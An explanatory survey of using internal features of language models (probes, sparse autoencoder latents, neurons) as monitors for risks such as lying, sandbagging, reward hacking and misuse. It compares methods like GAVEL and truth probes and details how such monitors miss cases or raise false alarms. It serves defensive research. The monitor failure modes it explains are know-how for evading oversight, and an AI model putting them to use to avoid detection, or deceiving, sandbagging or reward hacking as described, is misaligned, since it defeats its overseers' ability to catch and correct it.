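# Reusing internal features found for one purpose as monitors for a different risk

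## What internal features are and what it means to reuse one

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's language model GPT-4o that is strongest on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The pattern was also more active in a copy of the model they had trained to cheat on coding tests, although that copy scored 0% on their main test for malicious or unethical answers.

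Reusing an internal feature means taking a pattern that researchers found while studying one subject, such as truthfulness, toxicity or unusual inputs, and monitoring it for signs of a different problem, such as lying, broad misbehaviour or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The source task is the original purpose or dataset, and the target risk is the behaviour researchers later want to catch.

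### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and sends them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, an activation holds 8,192 numbers. Each layer adds its contribution to the numbers it receives, so information from early layers can persist into later ones. This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel that every part of the model reads from and writes to. Most of the monitors discussed below also read from it.

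A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its output for a given token is one number. A neuron is easy to interpret if, for example, that number is high on the word "blue" and near zero everywhere else. But neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than an activation has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons.

Much research therefore studies directions. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products (the dot product) gives a single score for how far the activation points in that direction. Researchers work on the assumption that many concepts correspond to directions. This assumption has known exceptions, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

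A feature is a direction, neuron or learned unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour. The weaker definition is enough for a monitor, which only has to go off at the right times.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. The simplest version needs no training. Researchers collect activations from texts that show a behaviour and from texts that do not, average each group, and subtract:

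d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation with the behaviour and μ⁻ the average without it. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two lying replies give (3, 1) and (5, 1), with average (4, 1); two honest replies give (1, 1) and (1, 3), with average (1, 2). The difference-of-means direction is (3, −1). A new reply with activation (3, 2) scores 3 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = 7. To classify replies, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) puts the boundary halfway between the scores of the two averages. In this example the averages score 11 and 1, so the boundary is 6 and the new reply counts as a lie.

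The main alternative is logistic regression, which fits the weights w and an offset b to the labelled examples and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With w = (2, −1) and b = −3, the reply at (3, 2) gives 6 − 2 − 3 = 1, and p is about 0.73. Researchers often rescale the inputs first, as in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), so that numbers with a large range do not dominate. Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions from the same data. The difference of means depends only on the two group averages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. Logistic regression adjusts to every training example and can separate groups even when the difference between their averages separates them poorly.

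A probe's high score shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanied the property in the training texts, and this error will go unnoticed as long as the probe is used on similar texts.

### Sparse autoencoders

Someone has to choose a probe's concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a few active units out of a very large set, and each unit is a latent. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the standard form, an encoder followed by a decoder. With ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, it reads:

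a = ReLU(W x + c), x̂ = D a + c′

The encoder weights W and offsets c turn the activation x into latent values a. The decoder weights D and offsets c′ turn those values back into an approximation of x. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many latents active at once.

Suppose the activation is again (3, 2) and there are four latents, with encoder weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1) and offsets −1, −2.5, 0 and −1.5. Their values before ReLU are 2, −0.5, −3 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the first latent is active, with a value of 2. If its decoder direction is (1.4, 1.1) and the decoder offsets are zero, the reconstruction is (2.8, 2.2), which is close to the original.

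Real SAEs are far larger, and Wang and colleagues used one with 2.1 million latents. Researchers name a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, and the name is an interpretation that can be wrong. SAE latents are natural candidates for reuse because the catalogue exists before anyone has a particular risk in mind. Researchers can also find features without an SAE, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) lists several studies that found directions for misalignment this way.

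### Steering

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. In the two-number example, adding (3, −1) to the honest average (1, 2) gives the lying average (4, 1). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) scales all its directions this way, so that one unit of steering moves the average harmless activation onto the average bad one.

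### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A monitor consists of a feature or probe that scores each token, a rule for combining the scores, a threshold, and an action taken when the combined score passes the threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version that averages a linear score over all tokens of a prompt and triggers a safeguard when the average is above the threshold.

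Suppose a monitor gives these scores to ten cases:

- Bad cases: 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30
- Harmless cases: 0.75, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10

AUROC is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one. There are 25 possible pairs, and the bad case wins in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. A value of 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. No threshold enters the calculation. Recall is the share of bad cases on which the monitor fires, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it fires. Both depend on the threshold:

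| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.28 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* sets its default threshold where recall exceeds the false-positive rate by the most. Its stricter option is the 99th percentile of scores for harmless examples, which fixes the false-positive rate at 1% on the data used to set the threshold.

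A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many bad cases when its threshold is set to keep false positives low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the bad cases with the threshold set for 2% false positives on neutral turns, and 18.9% with the threshold set for 1%. AUROC averages over all pairs of bad and harmless cases, so a handful of harmless cases with very high scores barely lowers it. But those cases push a strict threshold up, so the probe misses many bad cases. Even a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

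### Three changes that reuse can involve

People use "reuse" for quite different steps, and the evidence each one needs is different.

The mildest kind of reuse applies a feature to new data for the same concept. For example, someone might run a deception probe on deceptive replies that other people wrote in another format. They would need to show that the direction tracks deception rather than incidental patterns in the training texts, which they can check by labelling some of the new examples. Probes often do poorly on such checks. Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, using pairs of identical replies, one following an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to be deceptive. Three of the probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs of the same kind. On role-play scenarios in which the replies differed, the best probe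 reached 0.706. An earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had reached 0.964 on those scenarios, so part of the drop may be due to the smaller model.

Harmfulness probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on prompts from the collection they were trained on, but between 0.67 and 0.84 on prompts by other authors. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes seem to have largely learned to detect how alarming a prompt sounds.

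Reusing a probe for a new concept is harder to justify, as when a probe for false statements is used to detect a model telling users what they want to hear. The direction has to track the original concept, and the model also has to represent both concepts along roughly the same direction. Further testing on the source task can't establish the second condition. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, and found that each probe worked well on the other kinds. On sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, AUROC fell to about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A probe fitted on lies in a setting where the user expects falsehoods scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, which is worse than guessing. A single probe fitted on all the kinds together worked well throughout,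 so a shared direction does exist, but finding it took labelled examples of the behaviours that a reused probe is supposed to catch without them.

Sometimes a new concept works surprisingly well. Barez and colleagues describe a difference-of-means probe built from a model's "yes" and "no" answers when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The probe detected inputs that triggered a hidden, trained-in bad behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers who built it suggested that the trigger shifts activations so much that many directions would separate inputs with the trigger from those without it. If that is right, the probe's success is weak evidence that the model represents "danger" in the sense the question suggests.

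Researchers can also turn a feature they found by analysis or steering into a monitor. A probe moved to a new concept has at least worked as a detector somewhere, whereas a steering feature may have no record as one. Steering shows that adding the direction changes the output, but a monitor works only if the direction is active when the behaviour arises by itself and inactive otherwise. The monitor will miss the behaviour if the model produces it without that direction, and it may raise false alarms if the direction is also active in harmless text, such as a novel with an unpleasant narrator.

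There is direct evidence that different latents often do the detecting and the steering. Arad and colleagues gave SAE latents in two of Google's Gemma 2 models an input score, for how closely they match the words that activate them, and an output score, for how strongly they push the model towards particular words. Few latents scored highly on both. One latent that responded strongly to the word "primary" had almost no useful effect on the output, while one that steered text towards hair had an input score of zero. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), pushing a latent whose direction lies in a crowded region also pushes its neighbours, so a steering result may not be due to the latent under test.

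Bajwa and Poesio compared how well whole directions work for detection and for steering. On high- and low-stakes conversations, logistic regression was slightly better at detection (0.774 against 0.737), while the difference of means was much better at changing the model's own judgment of the stakes. For sycophancy, the best detector was instead a difference-of-means probe, which they never tried for steering. So a direction that steers well may also detect well, but one has to measure whether it does.

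In practice, several of these changes happen together. The toxic-character latent in GPT-4o was found through a search that relied on steering, and applying it to the cheating model changed the data, the kind of misbehaviour and the latent's function.

### Why researchers reuse features anyway

The strongest reason to reuse a feature is that good examples of the target risk are scarce. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. Strategic deception depends on what the other party will believe, as when a poker player bluffs, whereas an opossum that plays dead misleads by reflex. Detectors for strategic deception matter most for safety, but many existing test cases could be reflexive, or could be a model playing a part because the prompt asked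 for it. Model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault, supply more examples, but Smith and colleagues think many of these may also act by reflex. They argue that nobody can currently test whether a detector built on simple cases works on serious ones, not that it will fail. The shortage of examples therefore makes reusing a feature attractive but also makes it hard to show that the reuse succeeded.

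Another reason to use probes is that they cost little to run. The model has already computed its activations while answering, so a probe adds only a little arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same monitoring. They built those probes specifically to detect requests for help with cyberattacks; reusing an existing feature also saves the labelling and training. However, the same team found that standard probes trained on short prompts do badly on long ones.

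Finally, the text a model writes may leave out information a monitor needs. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for whether this text reflects the model's actual reasoning. A signal from the activations does not depend on the model writing out its reasoning.

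### What a reused monitor has to get right

Whether a reused feature makes a usable monitor depends first on transfer, which is how well a monitor fitted on the source task works on the target risk without refitting. The usual measure is AUROC, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor raises at a threshold that catches enough bad cases, or whether a threshold chosen on the source task still works on the target. Anyone who runs a monitor has to choose a threshold, but Bajwa and Poesio avoid the issue by reporting only AUROC, on the grounds that no threshold is comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data.

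Developers keep training their models, and a direction stored from an earlier version may no longer represent the same thing. Wang and colleagues were able to use the same SAE on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, but they note that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might require other tools. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants, fitting new probes each time. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it.

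## Building the monitor from single features, feature sets or a new probe

Building a monitor from a feature requires choosing which layer and unit to read, which sign counts as a warning, how to combine the readings, where to set the threshold and what action to take. A poor choice at any step can make the monitor fail even if the feature tracks its concept well.

### Layer, unit and sign

Researchers usually pick the layer by trying several and comparing scores on labelled data. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built monitors for harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B and got their most reliable results at layer 20. Accuracy also depends on where within the layer the monitor reads. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of block that write to the residual stream: attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP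 blocks, which process each token separately and contain the neurons. Their detectors caught an average of 95.5% of true cases when reading attention outputs and 82.3% when reading MLP outputs.

When a feature is reused as a monitor, its sign is easy to get wrong. An SAE latent is never negative, so a higher value means more of whatever it responds to. A neuron can go below zero, and its positive and negative values can mean different things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" only when its value is negative. A monitor that flagged only high positive values would miss every such case. For a probe trained on other data, a few labelled examples of the target risk will show whether the sign is right. Flipping the sign counts as refitting, though, so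 the improved score needs checking on fresh examples.

### One score from many tokens

The rule for combining token scores can decide the verdict. Suppose a conversation has eight tokens with these scores:

0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0

With a threshold of 0.5, the usual rules disagree:

| Rule | Combined score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | No |
| Maximum | 0.9 | Yes |
| Last token | 0.0 | No |

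The maximum classifies the conversation correctly if the fifth token completes a request for a poison recipe, and the mean does if the token belongs to a quotation from a crime novel. Lowering the threshold for the mean to 0.15 would catch this conversation but miss a longer version of it. Adding 72 tokens that each score 0.05 lowers the mean to 0.065, which is below that of a harmless conversation whose tokens all score 0.1. No threshold on the mean can then flag the longer conversation without also flagging the harmless one.

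Length causes a different problem for the maximum, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token passes the threshold with probability p, independently of the others, a conversation of n tokens sets off the alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 in 10,000, that is about 10% at 1,000 tokens and 63% at 10,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to score alike, so real rates probably rise more slowly, but a threshold that suits short conversations may still be too low for long ones.

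Reading a single late token avoids both problems if the model has gathered the relevant information there. For harmful requests, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found that taking the maximum generally worked best, but that reading only the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well.

The combining rule can also be learned. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained attention-pooled probes, which use two directions. One direction, q, determines how much each token counts, and the other, v, gives the token's score:

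score = Σₜ wₜ (v · xₜ), where wₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

If q · x is 0, 0 and 3 for three tokens, their weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91. With scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the combined score is 0.83, compared with a plain mean of 0.4. Training can push such a probe towards a plain mean by evening out the weights, or towards picking out a single token by concentrating the weight on it.

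### Threshold and action

The threshold should come from examples that played no part in training, because a probe usually separates its own training examples better than new ones. Rozenfeld and colleagues, for instance, held back 50 of the 150 misuse conversations they had for each category to set thresholds. (Thresholds set this way often fail on new kinds of data, which is a separate problem.)

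Where to put the threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a share r of requests is bad, a missed case costs M and a false alarm costs A, the expected cost per request is:

r × (1 − recall) × M + (1 − r) × false-positive rate × A

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the correct next word is "Anna". Munigety imagined a customer-service tool that gets the name wrong in 2% of its drafts. Each missed error costs $50 and each false alarm costs $0.42. Without a monitor, the 20 errors in 1,000 drafts would cost $1,000. A monitor built on SAE latents, with its threshold at an activation of 15, reduced the expected cost to $8.96.

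With those weights, one miss counts as much as 119 false alarms, so the best threshold lets almost nothing through. The weights are assumptions, and finding the wrong name in a sentence is much easier than finding deception. Nobody has good estimates of r or M for the risks that matter most in safety work, so choosing a threshold takes some judgment.

The threshold also depends on the action the monitor triggers. Rozenfeld and colleagues list three possible actions: stopping the model, replacing its output with a scripted reply, and steering its activations away from the behaviour. A monitor that cuts off users needs a stricter threshold than one that sends a conversation for a second check.

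### One feature, several features or a new probe

The simplest monitor uses a single SAE latent or neuron as found. It requires no training, so examples of the target risk are needed only to test it and set its threshold. It depends on that one unit matching the risk closely, which is less likely for a broad risk such as "harmful intent".

A monitor can also combine several features, using either a hand-written rule or a small classifier fitted to their values. A hand-written rule still needs few or no labelled examples of the target risk, and it can describe a risk that no single feature covers, as long as the catalogue has features for the parts of that risk.

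A new dense probe reads the whole activation instead of relying on catalogued features, with weights fitted to labelled examples of the target risk. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes trained specifically to detect reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the measure used to score it. This approach reuses a method but no earlier feature. A reused feature should still be compared with a dense probe, because anyone with enough labelled examples could train one instead.

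### GAVEL: written rules over small detectors

GAVEL is the most developed example of the rule-based design. Rozenfeld and colleagues took the idea from cybersecurity, where defenders share written rules for recognising attacks. They split misuse into "cognitive elements", which are small, recognisable things a model might be doing or writing about. They defined 23 elements in four groups: instructions to the user (such as "click" or "send money"), behaviours (threatening, posing as a human), tasks (creating content, building trust) and topics (taxation, electoral politics).

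For each element, they had GPT-4.1 write a few hundred short example texts. They then asked the monitored model to think about the element while revising each text, and recorded its attention outputs as it wrote. This gave cleaner signals than feeding the model the examples. A small recurrent network, which reads five tokens at a time, learned to estimate the probability of each element. The training texts show one element at a time, but the network can report several at once. In 54% of the malicious conversations it detected, some tokens had more than one active element.

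Rules then combine the elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for a tax scam is "threaten AND taxation". The phishing rule requires content creation and at least one of three other elements: telling someone to click or enter something, telling someone to provide something, or personal information. The "threaten" detector also appears in the rules for racist and anti-LGBTQ content. Reusing detectors for a new risk means writing a new rule over them, which requires training only if the rule includes an element that has no detector yet.

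The tests covered nine kinds of misuse. Each had 100 misuse conversations left after setting the thresholds and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, such as questions about an ethnic group's history for the racism category. The table gives averages for Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations not flagged.

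| Monitor | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | under 1% |
| Activation classifier trained on each misuse category | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, a moderation model that reads text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |

These figures imply that GAVEL and the activation classifier each caught a little over nine in ten cases of misuse. GAVEL did better almost entirely because it raised fewer false alarms. More than half of the classifier's false alarms came from one category, phishing, where it flagged 35% of harmless conversations. A classifier trained on whole phishing conversations can easily learn to recognise the subject, whereas GAVEL's rule also requires particular things to happen in the conversation.

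GAVEL also detected misuse that was harder to see in the text. GPT-4, which was told what to look for, did as well as GAVEL on plain conversations. After the researchers mixed in harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught only 12% of the conversations that fed a user's delusions and 15% of the election propaganda, while GAVEL caught more than 85% in every category. In Spanish and Mandarin, GAVEL's recall was at least 86% in all four categories tested, although the example texts were in English.

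The near-zero false-positive rate may be too low because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, and the same people wrote the rules and chose the test categories. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and 0.8% of a second collection of everyday dialogues. One possible reason for the higher figure is that several rules running together have more chances to fire.

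The time window may also contribute to false positives. An element usually counts as present if it appears on any token in the whole conversation, which amounts to taking the maximum over all tokens. A conversation in which the user asks for a threatening line of dialogue and later for help with a tax return would therefore satisfy the tax-scam rule. Shorter windows are possible, and Rozenfeld and colleagues leave finding better ones to future work.

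### SAE latents against dense probes

Rozenfeld and colleagues had to train their detectors. Using latents from an existing SAE would avoid that training, and two groups tested in 2025 whether such latents are good enough to serve as detectors.

The DeepMind team wanted to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, whether or not the model went on to refuse. They combined dangerous requests from the HarmBench benchmark with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make surface cues unreliable, they wrapped some dangerous requests in jailbreaks (text designed to get a model to comply) and made some alarming prompts harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. A further 3,850 examples from other collections used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from training.

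Dense linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE discards information that a harmful-intent monitor needs. Alternatively, they suggest, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the dense probe may work by combining many related concepts. After these and similar results elsewhere, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

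Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test with 113 yes-or-no datasets, whose questions ranged from whether a sentence is grammatical to whether a headline made the front page. For each dataset, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. To simulate a practitioner choosing between methods, they then picked the one that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. They picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

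The researchers expected latents to help when data are poor, so they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class rare, and flipped some of the labels. SAE probes did not help on average in any of these conditions, and they generalised worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts.

The result for small training sets matters for reuse because the main reason to reuse a feature is a shortage of labelled examples. But the SAE probes had to select their latents using the same few examples. The experiment didn't test picking a latent by reading its description, which requires no labelled examples.

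Weak baselines can make SAE probes look better than they are. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when SAE probes could use each latent's maximum over all tokens while the ordinary probes still read only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods could also use attention pooling.

One of their results does favour latents. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. On those mislabelled sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was more accurate than logistic regression on the full activations. A plausible explanation is that the SAE learned the latent without labels, so it could not learn the labels' errors. Across all the sentences, the methods were about equally accurate.

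Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments reveal little about SAEs. He argued that they test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise better. He would accept as fair a test in which people read the latents' descriptions and removed the irrelevant ones from the probe. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that the size of the gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

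Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to the test Marks wanted, using OpenAI's o1 to judge which latents were relevant. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC on unfamiliar texts by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost when moved to those texts.

The objection changes little for someone choosing a monitor. If there are enough labelled examples to fit a probe on latents, these results favour fitting a dense probe instead. Latents remain useful for finding out what a probe has picked up. The DeepMind team used them to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before the comparison.

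### Why a readable label is not a validated detector

Language models write most of the labels in SAE catalogues, and some are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the catalogue for "Italy" would have missed it.

A latent can also miss many cases even when its description is correct. A latent for mentions of living rooms reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French. Its top examples did not reveal this gap because they show only where the latent fires.

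Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a latent and asked it for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activate it. Of 1,347 latents with highly interpretable activations in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor generated texts do not explain these failures, since human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples hidden among them.

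About 6% of the readable latents were poor detectors of their own concept. That figure excludes latents that were rarely active or that stopped firing on shortened versions of their own examples, which together made up about four-fifths of the latents sampled in this SAE. The test also counted any activation above zero as a detection, so a monitor with a higher threshold would miss more.

Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity. One known cause of misses is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a mathematics latent may not activate on algebra because an algebra latent does. An SAE large enough to have a latent for every kind of fraud might therefore have a general "fraud" latent that misses some kinds. To find these misses, a monitor's test set should include cases of the target risk that do not resemble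 the latent's top examples.

Steering tests do not reveal features that never fire when their concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) calls these features "read-inert", and calls features "write-inert" if steering with them has no effect. Bal trained SAEs on a tiny artificial model whose true features were known, and counted a feature as found if some latent's direction closely matched it, ignoring the sign. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 features found this way (77%) had a matching latent that never fired when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 did (9%).

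Some of these failures occur because a small model can save space by storing two features that rarely occur together as opposite directions, say (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A latent that points along (1, 0) matches both if the sign is ignored. When the second feature is present, the latent's input is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so a monitor that reads the latent misses the second feature. Yet subtracting the latent's direction from the activations produces that feature, so the latent works well for steering. Bal found five such pairs.

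Evidence from real language models is limited. Bal checked 83 concepts against an SAE for GPT-2 small and found matching latents for only 7, one of which was inert.

A latent could also serve as a monitor while being a poor tool for steering. In Munigety's experiments with GPT-2 small, latents for particular names kept firing much as before when the prompts changed, but removing them had a much weaker effect on the model's answer.

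### What cleaner neurons change

Some of these problems are specific to SAEs, which are trained approximations of the model. Neurons are part of the model itself, and several groups argued in 2026 that researchers had given up on them too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few MLP neurons as SAE latents.

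In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October), Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

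The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the claim mainly for strong activations. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. A language model given a written description of a neuron could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

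*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron is readable, the number that matter for each token grows with model size.

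Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This helps with tracing how a model reaches an answer, but a monitor depends on when a neuron fires, and a neuron that adds a single concept can still fire in unrelated contexts. The "John" neuron, whose automated description does not mention "John", adds that word both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. A password-cracking monitor built on this neuron would therefore raise false alarms on text about the Bible.

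The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report is also weak evidence about false alarms, because random text is easy to tell apart from text about a neuron's subject. A monitor has to distinguish a request for a poison from a question about poison in a detective story.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on neurons as monitors. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as trained classifiers. For steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

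This fits the SAE results. Unfitted neurons are a reasonable place to start when there are no labelled examples of a risk, and using them doesn't require training an SAE. Once there are enough examples to train a classifier, the classifier will usually detect the risk better.

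## Truthfulness directions used to detect lying

Researchers have tried to build lie detectors from directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones, because thousands of such statements are easy to write, whereas serious lies with reliable labels are scarce.

### From true statements to lies

Several groups found truthfulness directions between 2022 and 2024, and Ying and colleagues review this work. Burns and colleagues found one from pairs of contrasting answers, without labels. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, and Marks and Tegmark found that a linear probe could do this.

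Levinstein and Herrmann showed that truth probes trained on affirmative statements ("Paris is in France") failed on negated ones ("Paris is not in Spain"). In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained that activations contain one direction for truth in general and another that depends on whether the statement is negated, and that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two. Adding negated statements to the training data separates them. But probes kept failing in other ways, and work in 2025 found that the truth directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other. Some researchers concluded that models represent truth in several ways.

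Even a perfect truth probe would not be a lie detector, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, count an assertion as a lie if the model believes it is false. They judge what the model believes by what it says consistently when it has no reason to lie. By this definition, a model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date is not lying, but a model that gives a date it believes is wrong is lying even if the date happens to be right.

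Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies from Llama-3.3-70B. Every reply read "I do not know the answer," so a reply was a lie only if the model knew the answer. The team's main detectors used directions between deceptive and honest characters that the model had role-played. These detectors scored about 0.72, but random directions reached 0.733 on the same replies, so the scores are weak evidence that the detectors can identify lies.

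A direction pointing from questions the model could answer to questions nobody can answer scored higher, at 0.793. It also beat random directions on a Mistral model and, narrowly, on a Qwen model, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions, so the direction's scores may partly reflect the topic.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

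Ying and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether truth probes can detect lies. They had Gemini-3-Pro write about 600 true and 600 false claims for each of four kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, and facts within fiction, such as who carried the One Ring. A fifth set, from an existing ethics benchmark, labelled everyday actions as wrong or not wrong. They entered each claim as a reply by Llama-3.3-70B, averaged the layer-33 activations over the reply, and fitted a logistic regression for each kind.

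Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new claims of its own kind, and each worked well on the other four kinds. The team chose the layer and type of probe for good transfer among these five kinds, which inflates the transfer results a little. The probes also worked on some older tests of dishonesty, including insider trading, role-played lies and sandbagging.

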